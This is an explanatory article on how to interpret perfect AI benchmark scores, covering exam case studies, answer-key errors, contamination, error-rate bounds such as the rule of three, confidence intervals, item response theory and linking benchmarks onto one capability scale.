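# What a Perfect Benchmark Score Shows, and What Harder Follow-up Tests Reveal

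## What does a perfect score on a benchmark mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each question or task is an item. A person or a program marks the model's output against an answer key, which holds the correct answers or, for programming tasks, automatic tests that the code must pass. Terms vary between groups. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" for what many researchers call a benchmark, and "trial" for a single attempt at an item. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, produced this guide for outside testers.

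A benchmark is usually a proxy for a broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, uses GSM8K as an example. GSM8K's makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, so they used grade-school word problems and counted an answer as right if it matched the key exactly. In the review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring.

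A benchmark score is usually the percentage of items the model answers correctly, so 190 right answers on a 200-item benchmark make 95%. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same item differently the next time. Testers therefore often run each item several times and average the results. This gives pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at an item succeeds, averaged over items. Because of this averaging, the number of problems solved may not be a whole number. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), for example, reports that the company's GPT-4o model solved an average of 1.8 out of 15 problems on a competition exam. School exams may also give partial credit, such as three points out of six for a half-good answer.

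A reader who sees a score of 100% knows the result on every item in the benchmark, which isn't true of a score of 95%, because many different sets of failures could produce it. But the reader still has no results from outside the benchmark, and those are usually what people want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

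### A Dutch school exam in 2024

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A week later, de Winter, Dodou and Eisma, mechanical engineering researchers at Delft University of Technology, submitted *System 2 Thinking in OpenAI's o1-Preview Model* (2024), which tested the model on the 2023 final exam in Mathematics B, the abstract mathematics course in the highest stream of Dutch secondary school. The exam had 19 questions worth 76 points. The researchers sent the questions one at a time, in Dutch. They left out the figures because o1-preview could not take images, and adjusted the wording of questions that relied on them. One of the researchers marked the answers with the official key. For comparison, they also gave the exam to GPT-4o, which lacks the built-in reasoning.

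o1-preview scored 76 out of 76. It needed about ten minutes, where students get three hours. The 16,414 students who took the exam averaged 40.63 points, and 24 of them had full marks.

Then the researchers ran the whole exam again with the same prompts, and o1-preview scored 74. It lost two points on Question 16, a geometry problem on which students had averaged 0.94 points out of 6. In twenty more attempts at that question, the model gave 12 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. It was also inconsistent on two other questions, with 6 mistakes in 20 attempts on Question 3 and 5 in 20 on Question 11.

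The model might also have seen the answers during training, because the 2023 exam and its key went online that spring and OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end of the model's training data. So the researchers also tested the model on the exam of May 23, 2024, which had 18 questions and was again worth 76 points. They also added o1-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model.

| Exam | o1-preview | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
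|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first attempt | 76 | 66 | not tested |
| 2023, second attempt | 74 | 62 | not tested |
| 2024 | 71 | 60 | 72 |

De Winter and colleagues concluded that leaked answers were not a factor and that the slightly lower score in 2024 looked like coincidence. The model lost one point for a rounding error, and it answered another missed question correctly in 89% of repeated attempts. Their broad claim holds up if OpenAI's stated training cutoff is accurate, because the exam on which the model scored 71 out of 76 did not exist by then and its answers could not have been memorized.

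o1-preview ranked lower among students on the 2024 exam than on the 2023 exam. In 2023 it scored 74 points, and 54 students (0.3%) scored higher. In 2024 it scored 71 points, and 292 students (2.2%) scored higher. If the 2024 exam were simply harder, the students' marks should have dropped too, and the model's rank should have stayed about the same. Three sittings are too few to tell whether chance, some memory of the 2023 answer key or the missing figures made the difference.

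Models soon earned full marks on school exams elsewhere. Setälä, Sikström and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Evolving Large Language Models in Upper Secondary Mathematics*, tested successive models on the Finnish matriculation exam and found that scores rose from middling to perfect or nearly perfect. Godoy (2025), in *Alvorada-Bench*, gave twenty models 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. OpenAI's o3 answered every question correctly in the languages part of one national exam, but the models were less accurate in mathematics and on the entrance exams for two engineering schools.

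### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People often say that a model with a score like 76 out of 76 has hit the ceiling. "Ceiling" can refer to three different quantities, and the Dutch exam helps distinguish them.

The test maximum is the highest score the scoring rule allows, such as 76 points in Mathematics B or 100% on most benchmarks. The test's designers set it before any model answers a question.

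A model's ability limit is the hardest work it can do, whether or not the test includes work that hard. A perfect score doesn't show how far that limit is above the test's hardest item. Suppose the hardest item requires ability of level 10. A solver at level 11 and a solver at level 50 will both get everything right, and because their answer sheets are identical, no statistical analysis of the sheets can recover the difference in ability. Similarly, an income survey whose top box is "€100,000 or more" can't distinguish a dentist from a billionaire.

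Finding a model's limit requires harder questions. OpenAI had tested o1-preview that same month on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. The model solved 44.6% of the problems at a single attempt, and 56.7% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts. So with one attempt per problem, a model with full marks on one exam for school pupils failed more than half of another. De Winter and colleagues knew of this kind of gap and cite a score of 62.3% for o1-mini on HARDMath, a set of advanced problems in applied mathematics. These models are long out of date, but the same reasoning applies to any model and any test.

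A model can also be closer to its limit than a perfect score suggests. After completing the exam without a mistake, o1-preview got Question 16 wrong in 8 of 20 later attempts, so that question was already at the limit of what it could do.

Mistakes in the answer key also limit scores, because a solver who answers every question correctly loses the mark wherever the key is wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark on which models sort documents into categories, and finds that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test pages share that error rate, a solver who always named the true category would score about 89.5%. A model can score higher only by repeating wrong labels, so one that scores 98.8%, a result the audit discusses, must be matching many of them.

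*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn, includes an estimate of how accurate its test labels are. Two sources of labels agreed on 62.3% of the test clips, and those labels were 99.3% accurate. Labels for the other clips were 93.5% accurate. The weighted average is 0.623 × 99.3 + 0.377 × 93.5, or about 97.1%, and a score much above that would mean matching errors in the labels. The estimate is rough because it rests on one listener's judgment of 197 clips, but the best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were clearly not what held it back.

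Benchmark problems are sometimes flawed. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. The physicists corrected 29 of the problems or their reference solutions and removed one problem. Under the same grading procedure, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% on the original version to 87.2% on the corrected one. Even a physicist who made no mistakes could not have counted on scoring near 100% on the original version, because some problems left out an assumption that the answer depended on.

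A strong solver could get the maximum score on the 2023 Dutch exam, since 24 students did. That may not be true every year. The Delft mathematician Klaas Pieter Hart worked through the 2026 papers, and in *Opmerkingen over de eindexamens wiskunde B vwo van 2026* (Hart, 2026) he complains that some questions and their official worked answers are not entirely correct. He attributes this to the examiners' habit of making things too easy for the pupil.

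If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on even a few items, a model can only score 100% by giving the wrong answer to each of them. It might do so because it made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, guessed, or had seen the key. On such a benchmark, a score slightly below 100% would be better evidence of sound work. For this reason, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation relative to a ceiling that researchers infer from data, which may be below 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near that ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them.

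### Rival readings of a perfect score

Several explanations fit a perfect score, and more than one of them can be true at once.

The obvious explanation for a perfect score is that the model has mastered this kind of work and would also answer new questions of the same sort correctly. In the Dutch case, the 71 points on an exam from after the training cutoff are evidence that this explanation is at least largely right.

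A perfect score can also mean that the test was easy, or that it was too short for occasional errors to show up, and nineteen questions is not many. How easy a test is depends on who is taking it. In Examenblad.nl's *Quick scan 23116 VWO wiskunde B 2023 tijdvak 1* (2023), 61% of 919 respondents called the 2023 exam difficult or too difficult, and 79% found it too long for the time available. Time pressure is a large part of what makes an exam hard for students, but it hardly affects a program that finishes in ten minutes.

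Luck is a third possible explanation for the perfect score, and the repeated attempts let us roughly estimate its effect. o1-preview answered Questions 3, 11 and 16 correctly in 14, 15 and 12 out of 20 attempts, respectively. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting all three right in one sitting is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.60, or about 32%. Even if the model never failed on the other sixteen questions, it would get full marks in only about one sitting out of three, so luck probably contributed to its perfect score in the first sitting.

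A perfect score can also result from contamination, which is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. A model trained on an item can recall the answer without working it out. Contamination can be partial and unintended. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that about 35.2% of the benchmark's test pages have a near-duplicate among the pages meant for training.

Finally, the model may make kinds of errors that the test doesn't cover. Bean and colleagues give the AIME as an example. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's success on them does not predict how it will handle larger numbers. Similarly, the version of the Dutch exam that o1-preview took had no figures, so the result is no evidence that the model could read a graph.

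Within weeks of the same model's release, the computer scientist Ernest Davis found a similar weakness, which he reported in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024). He gave the model 105 high-school and college-level problems that he and Scott Aaronson had written a year earlier. It solved about 90, and most of its failures involved visualizing spatial relationships. For example, when asked what an astronaut on the far side of the moon would see during an eclipse, it gave the same answers as for an astronaut on the near side, although the moon blocks the view of the earth from the far side.

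## How high could the error rate be behind a perfect score?

A model that makes occasional mistakes can still get a perfect score on a short test. We can't determine the model's error rate from the score alone, but we can use a short calculation to find the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with it.

Suppose a model gets a fraction p of a certain kind of question wrong, and a test has n questions of that kind, drawn at random. The chance of one right answer is 1 − p, so the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 10% error rate would get a perfect score on about 21% of 15-question tests, because 0.9^15 is about 0.21. At a 20% error rate, that falls to about 3.5%.

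By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate p if it would produce a perfect score on n questions less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. It comes from taking logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, where ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is about −3.

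The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far. The paper recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. The exact formula is better for shorter tests.

| Items | A benchmark of this size | Highest plausible error rate | 3/n | Chance of a perfect score at a 1% error rate |
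|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | AIME II 2025, one paper of the competition exam | 18.1% | 20.0% | 86% |
| 30 | AIME 2025, both papers together | 9.5% | 10.0% | 74% |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 1.5% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified, software repair tasks | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 100% on AIME 2025, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Because the test has only 30 problems, a perfect score is compatible with any error rate from zero to 9.5%. The scores are strong evidence that each model fails fewer than a quarter of such problems, but they give almost no indication of whether it fails one in a hundred.

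On multiple-choice tests, the bound applies only to wrong answers, and some correct answers may be lucky guesses. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so random guesses would be right about a quarter of the time. If all of a model's wrong answers came from random guessing, a 1.5% rate of wrong answers would mean that it guessed on about 2% of the questions.

### Why the usual error bar disappears

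Researchers who report error bars on benchmark scores usually take the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. The standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. When s = 1, the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width whether the test had three questions or three thousand.

The formula fails because it uses the observed score in place of the true accuracy, which is unknown. Only a true accuracy of exactly 100% would guarantee a perfect score every time. Another common method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much the score varies between them. It fails too, because when every observed answer is right, every new sample also has a perfect score.

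Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both methods collapsing in this way on real results from AIME II 2025. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval for large samples.) They also used 80,000 simulated tests to measure how often the intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on shorter ones.

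The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over strong and weak models, and the shortfall is larger near the top of the scale. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 100% on about 21% of 30-question tests. Each time, the usual interval has no width and misses the true accuracy. Overall, the interval contains this model's true accuracy only about 78% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval (described below). The Wilson interval is calculated using the spread expected at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed score. After a perfect score, its lower end is n/(n + 3.84), or 88.6% for 30 questions. They also tested the Clopper–Pearson interval, which includes every accuracy that an exact calculation can't rule out. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, but they found it wider than necessary. Its lower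 end after a perfect score on 30 questions is 88.4%.

These figures allow for error rates of 11.4% and 11.6%, slightly more than the 9.5% in the table, because a standard two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of being wrong on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. Either is defensible, as long as the reader knows which one was used.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on current Australian clinical policy, sets a pass mark of 95%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 items correctly, or 92.7%, with a Wilson interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The interval included the pass mark, so the verdict was "undecided". If the model had answered all 137 items correctly, the interval would have started at 97.3%, and the model would have passed. A perfect score on a test of this length can show that a model meets a 95% standard, but not that it meets a 99% standard.

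### The Bayesian version

The bound of 9.5% doesn't mean that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 9.5%. To calculate that chance, we need a prior, which describes how likely each accuracy seemed before the test.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each right answer then multiplies the weight on an accuracy θ by θ. After 30 right answers, the weight is proportional to θ^30, which is a Beta(31, 1) distribution. The probability that the true accuracy is below x is x^31. Setting this to 0.05 gives x = 0.908, so there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 9.2%. The mean error rate is 1/32, or 3.1%, and the probability that it is below 1% is only 27%.

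The uniform prior assumes a 50% chance that the model gets most questions wrong, which is implausible for a leading model on a school exam, so the prior isn't neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no failures. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that puts more weight on accuracies near 0 and 100%, the bound for 30 questions falls from 9.2% to about 6.2%.

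Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the risk is no more than 1.8%. But doctors knew that the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients. With a prior based on that figure, the bound falls to 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they already know. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior, because people can argue over any other choice and a bad one biases the result.

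The uniform prior seems the better default for a published benchmark score, because readers can check it and don't have to trust the developer's opinion of its own model. But a company that has already tested a model on thousands of similar tasks has good reason to use that record.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false positive rate seems cautious, but it gave only a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the average of a distribution based on expert advice. Similarly, someone estimating the number of failures in 1,000 new tasks after a perfect score on 30 should start from the average of 3.1%, or about 31 failures, rather than the bound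 of 9.5%.

### Items that resemble one another

All of these calculations treat each item as separate evidence, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar items. GSM-Symbolic, for example, turns grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates and fills in different names and numbers. A model that solves one version will usually solve the next, so the tenth adds little information.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Each test had 100 problems, either one from each of 100 templates or 10 versions each of 10 templates. Across random draws of problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10. Intervals that ignored which problems shared a template contained the true score in 99% of draws with 100 templates, but only 51%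 with 10.

The usual correction is to divide the number of items by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get an effective sample size. Here m is the number of items per family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Qiu estimated ρ = 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, so with 10 versions per template the design effect is about 7.7, and 100 problems count as about 13 independent ones. A perfect score on them would then allow an error rate of up to about 20%, instead of 3%.

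That is only a rule of thumb, because the formula for the bound assumes independent items. A perfect score also can't be used to estimate ρ, because nothing varies between families or within them, so the estimate has to come from other models' results. Qiu tried this on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical effect on 119 others to within 3%, provided the test drew on at least two projects. The tasks in a project were also much less alike than the versions of a template, with a median ρ of 0.034.

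*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is at the other extreme. It derives an average of about 45 questions from each rule, and has a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size between 127 and 133. Running the same items again doesn't solve the problem of a small effective sample either. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) estimates that 256 attempts per problem can be worth only about two independent observations when the aim is to measure average accuracy.

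### Work that the test leaves out

The bound also applies only to the population the items were drawn from, and benchmark designers often don't draw them from any defined population. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be available, and 27.0% did so partly.

Suppose four fifths of the work a company gives a model resembles GPQA Diamond and the other fifth resembles nothing in it. A perfect score limits the error rate on the first part to 1.5% but puts no limit on the second, so the overall error rate could be as high as 21%. Adding more questions like those in GPQA Diamond would hardly change that figure.

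Even small differences in the inputs can affect a model's error rate. Kim and colleagues gave models about 100,000 versions of each of several GSM8K problems. In one problem, someone makes coffee with sugar and water in a given ratio. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 86% of the failures came from versions in which the water term was 1, because the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly. A test with few such versions would overstate the model's reliability for a user who often met them.

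### Choosing the best of many runs

A perfect score means less if someone picked it after seeing the results. A model with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of a perfect score on one run of a 30-question test. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one perfect score is 91%. If a developer makes ten runs and reports only the best, the highest plausible error rate rises from 9.5% to about 16%. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting every run, as the Delft researchers did with both of o1-preview's attempts at the 2023 exam.

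The same thing happens when many models take one test and attention goes to the winner. The top model is usually good, but it was probably also lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect, known as the winner's curse, by repeatedly drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each subset, and comparing the winner's score there with its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

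To check the method, they ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. For a perfect score, though, testing the model on new tasks is a better check. A model with no errors scores 100% on every subset of the original tasks, so the method finds little or nothing to correct, however lucky the model was.

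### Estimating failures too rare to catch

The rule of three also gives the test length needed to show that the error rate is below a given limit. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, a model must answer 299 independent items without a mistake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for safety tests with no harmful outputs. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 items, and a limit of 0.001% about 300,000.

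Kim and colleagues reduced the number of model runs needed by using importance sampling, which looks for failures where they are most likely. They started with random versions of a problem, identified which names and numbers went with wrong answers, and then generated more versions like those. This alone would exaggerate the error rate, so they counted each failure for less in proportion to how much they had oversampled it. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate, but the reduction was often less than fivefold.

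The estimates also distinguished between models that an ordinary test could not tell apart. On one problem, when the majority answer from 16 attempts was used, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.061%. Some combinations of model and problem produced no failures in a million samples. For those, the error rate is known only to be below 0.00053%, at the stricter 99% confidence level the researchers used.

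*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model fails when failures on a single prompt are rare. The models studied had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to avoid a particular mistake. In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens. A plain equality test counts as a failure because the time it takes can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts usually contain no failures, either before or after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

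The method has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** At each word or word fragment, the researchers compare the probabilities from the original and fine-tuned models. They then push the probabilities in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning, past the original model, until the mistake becomes common.
2. **Locate.** They look for a strength of amplification at which failures are frequent but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a roughly straight line. They find it by measuring how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original, so nobody has to mark any answers at this stage.
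3. **Estimate.** They mark 1,024 answers at that one setting. The share of failures gives a point on the line, and the probabilities of the failed answers give its slope. Following the line back down gives the failure rates of the original and fine-tuned models.

In the example, 124 of the 1,024 answers, or about 12%, failed at a setting 5.5 steps away from the fine-tuned model. Suppose the failure rate falls fivefold with each step toward the fine-tuned model. Over 5.5 steps it would fall by a factor of about 7,000, to roughly 0.002%.

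Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts from much larger samples. Of these, 37 were within a factor of three of the count, and the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4. The method worked for failure rates down to about 0.001%, where a direct count can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The least accurate estimates were for longer pieces of code, where one was about eight times too low and another five times too high. A factor of three is a wide margin for most purposes, but an estimate that close is much more informative than knowing only that a test found no failures.

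The method requires the full word probabilities of both versions of a model, so it suits developers and people who study open-weight models, but not outside testers who can see only the answers. The evidence so far comes from one fairly small model and short coding tasks. Someone must also specify the failure in advance and write a prompt that can trigger it, so the method can't estimate how often a model makes a mistake nobody has thought of.

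## When does a test stop being able to rank models?

People use benchmarks to choose between models as well as to estimate how often one model fails. But a test can't rank two models that both get full marks, and a longer test of the same difficulty may not help. Item response theory, a statistical model that grew out of educational testing, explains why. It estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items on one scale.

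### The ability behind a perfect score

The simplest version, called the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

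Suppose a test has five items, with difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a model gets all five right. We usually estimate the model's ability, θ, by finding the value that makes this result most likely. If the answers are independent, the likelihood is the product of the model's chances of getting each item right. At θ = 2 these chances are 95%, 92%, 88%, 82% and 73%, and their product is about 0.46. The product is about 0.89 at θ = 4 and about 0.98 at θ = 6. It keeps rising toward 1 as θ increases, so there is no finite best estimate.

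In the Rasch model, the best estimate of ability is the level at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. With one wrong answer out of five, that estimate is finite, at about θ = 1.5. A perfect score has no finite estimate, because the expected number reaches five only at infinite ability.

Statistical programs still have to report a number. Facets, a program for fitting Rasch models, subtracts 0.3 of a point from a perfect score by default, according to its manual page *Xtreme (extreme score adjustment)*, from Winsteps. On the five-item test, that gives an ability of about 3.0. Subtracting 0.5 would give 2.4 and 0.1 would give 4.1, so the estimate depends heavily on how much is subtracted.

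*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, a technical note on such conventions, defends them with a Bayesian argument. Whoever gave the test must have thought it suitable for the person taking it, so a person with a perfect score is probably only a little above the test's range. This is reasonable when a teacher chooses a test for a pupil, but less convincing for AI models, because developers often run the same familiar benchmarks on each new model, whether or not the difficulty is still suitable.

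### Why only harder items help

Item response theory also measures how much an item can tell us about a test-taker's ability. In the Rasch model, this quantity, called information, is P(1 − P). It is highest, at 0.25, when the test-taker has a 50% chance, and falls toward zero when success or failure is nearly certain. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For the five-item test:

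| Ability θ | Chance of five right answers | Total information | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 89% | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.02 | 8.0 |

For a model at θ = 4, one new item of difficulty 4 provides more than twice as much information as the original five items combined, and about as much as 14 items of difficulty 0.

Of two strong models, one at θ = 4 fails an item of difficulty 0 about 1.8% of the time, and one at θ = 6 fails it about 0.25% of the time. A huge number of such easy items could in theory separate the two models, but errors in the answer key or in reading the model's output can easily be as common as these failures. On an item of difficulty 6, the same models succeed 12% and 50% of the time, so a few dozen such items would usually be enough to tell them apart.

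*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, comparing them to sensors that work only within a certain range. With 1,000 questions, a designer can measure precisely over a narrow range by making them all about equally hard, or more roughly over a wide range by varying their difficulty.

The post illustrates this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. If all we know about a model is that it scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, its estimated ECI is 161.6, give or take 0.75. If it scores 95%, the estimate is 176, give or take 4. By the same formula, the margin at 99% would be about 19 points, nearly as large as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

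Those margins are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if scores scatter as much near 100% as near 50%. The post acknowledges that scores usually scatter less near 100%. If the scatter shrinks as the ECI's current method assumes, the margin would be about 1.7 points at 95% and 4 points at 99%, and it would still grow without limit as the score approaches 100%.

A test that is too easy can also hide the effect of a change in how people use a model. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested whether AI planning assistants follow a user's preferences better if each preference comes with an example of a past decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the examples raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.094 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.002. But without them, Claude already had perfect scores on 35 of the 47 tasks and an average of 0.954, so it could not have gained more than 0.046. The examples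 might help Claude on harder tasks, or it might not need them.

### Putting two tests on one scale

A harder test can distinguish between strong models, but its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the old test. A score of 80% on a hard test may be more impressive than 100% on an easy one. Results from models run on both tests make the comparison possible.

Suppose model A scores 90% on the old test and 40% on the new one. If we treat each test as having a single difficulty and use the Rasch formula, A's ability is 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and 0.4 units below the new test's, so the new test is 2.6 units harder.

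Model B scored 100% on the old test, so we couldn't estimate its ability. On the new test it scores 80%, which puts it 1.4 units above the new test's difficulty and 4.0 units above the old one's. We needed model A to calculate the second figure, because B's perfect score doesn't determine the distance between the tests. We can now compare B with model C, which took only the old test and scored 70%, or 0.8 units above that test's difficulty. B is about 3.2 units more able than C.

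Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their formula is:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together, without data on when each model came out or how much computing power went into training it.

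The zero point of the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, at their high reasoning settings, have estimated capabilities of 2.28 and 2.51, based mainly on tests harder than WinoGrande. The formula predicts that they would score about 91% and 92% on WinoGrande, so WinoGrande alone could hardly separate them.

The research group Epoch AI, which led this work with Google DeepMind, uses a later version of the method for the ECI. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To qualify, a model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI adjusts the benchmarks to a common range, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch AI also keeps a qualifying model's scores outside that range, but it counts a score of 100% as 99.9% because the statistical distribution it uses can't produce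 a score of exactly 100%.

One benchmark can stop being able to rank models sooner than another of the same difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. But a model needs about 35 extra ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 165 is expected to score about 83% on WeirdML and 98% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but its scores approach 100% sooner as models improve.

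Linking is least reliable when a benchmark is new and most models fail it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores are on the flat, bottom part of the curve. Flawed items can cause a similar error among high scores. If mistakes in the answer key keep even excellent models at 90%, a formula with a ceiling of 100% will count the missing 10% as difficulty. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, suggests giving each benchmark its own ceiling to prevent this.

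Another practical problem described in the same post is that people stop running old tests. Eight of the older question-answering benchmarks in its data have no results from models newer than mid-2024, when most scores were already around 90%. Once a test is no longer run, it can be linked to newer models only indirectly.

### Above-level tests for gifted pupils

Schools have the same problem with pupils who get nearly everything right. Their solution is above-level testing, giving a younger pupil a test designed for older ones. The psychologist Leta Hollingworth pioneered the idea in 1916, according to the Davidson Institute, an American organization for gifted education. Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University later built national talent searches around it. According to the institute's *Discovering highly gifted students*, these searches look for pupils at or above the 97th percentile,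 or sometimes the 95th, on a test for their own grade. The pupils then take the SAT, a college admissions exam.

In the first mathematics search, in March 1972, 396 participants, mostly seventh- and eighth-graders, took the SAT's mathematics section, which has a maximum score of 800 (Stanley, 1981). Forty-nine percent of the boys scored at least 500, which was above the average for college-bound twelfth-grade boys. A 13-year-old had the highest score, 790, so even the SAT had little room left to measure this pupil's ability.

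Differences in ability above a school test's maximum seem to matter later in life. Even within the top 1% of pupils, higher test scores go with greater achievements in adulthood, according to the Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Gifted Education* (2018). This doesn't show that the same is true of AI models.

Stanley knew what an SAT score of 500 meant because many older students had already taken the test. Designers of a new AI benchmark often have only a few low scores to compare with.

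### Does difficulty have a single order?

All of this assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. If different items are hard for people and for models, a test designed to be harder may not measure strong models any better.

Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined this assumption in *GAOKAO-Eval* using China's college entrance exam, the Gaokao. They used the June 2024 exam and models released before it, so the models could not have seen the questions. Teachers experienced in marking the exam graded the written answers. The researchers rated question difficulty by combining human judgments with pairwise comparisons by language models.

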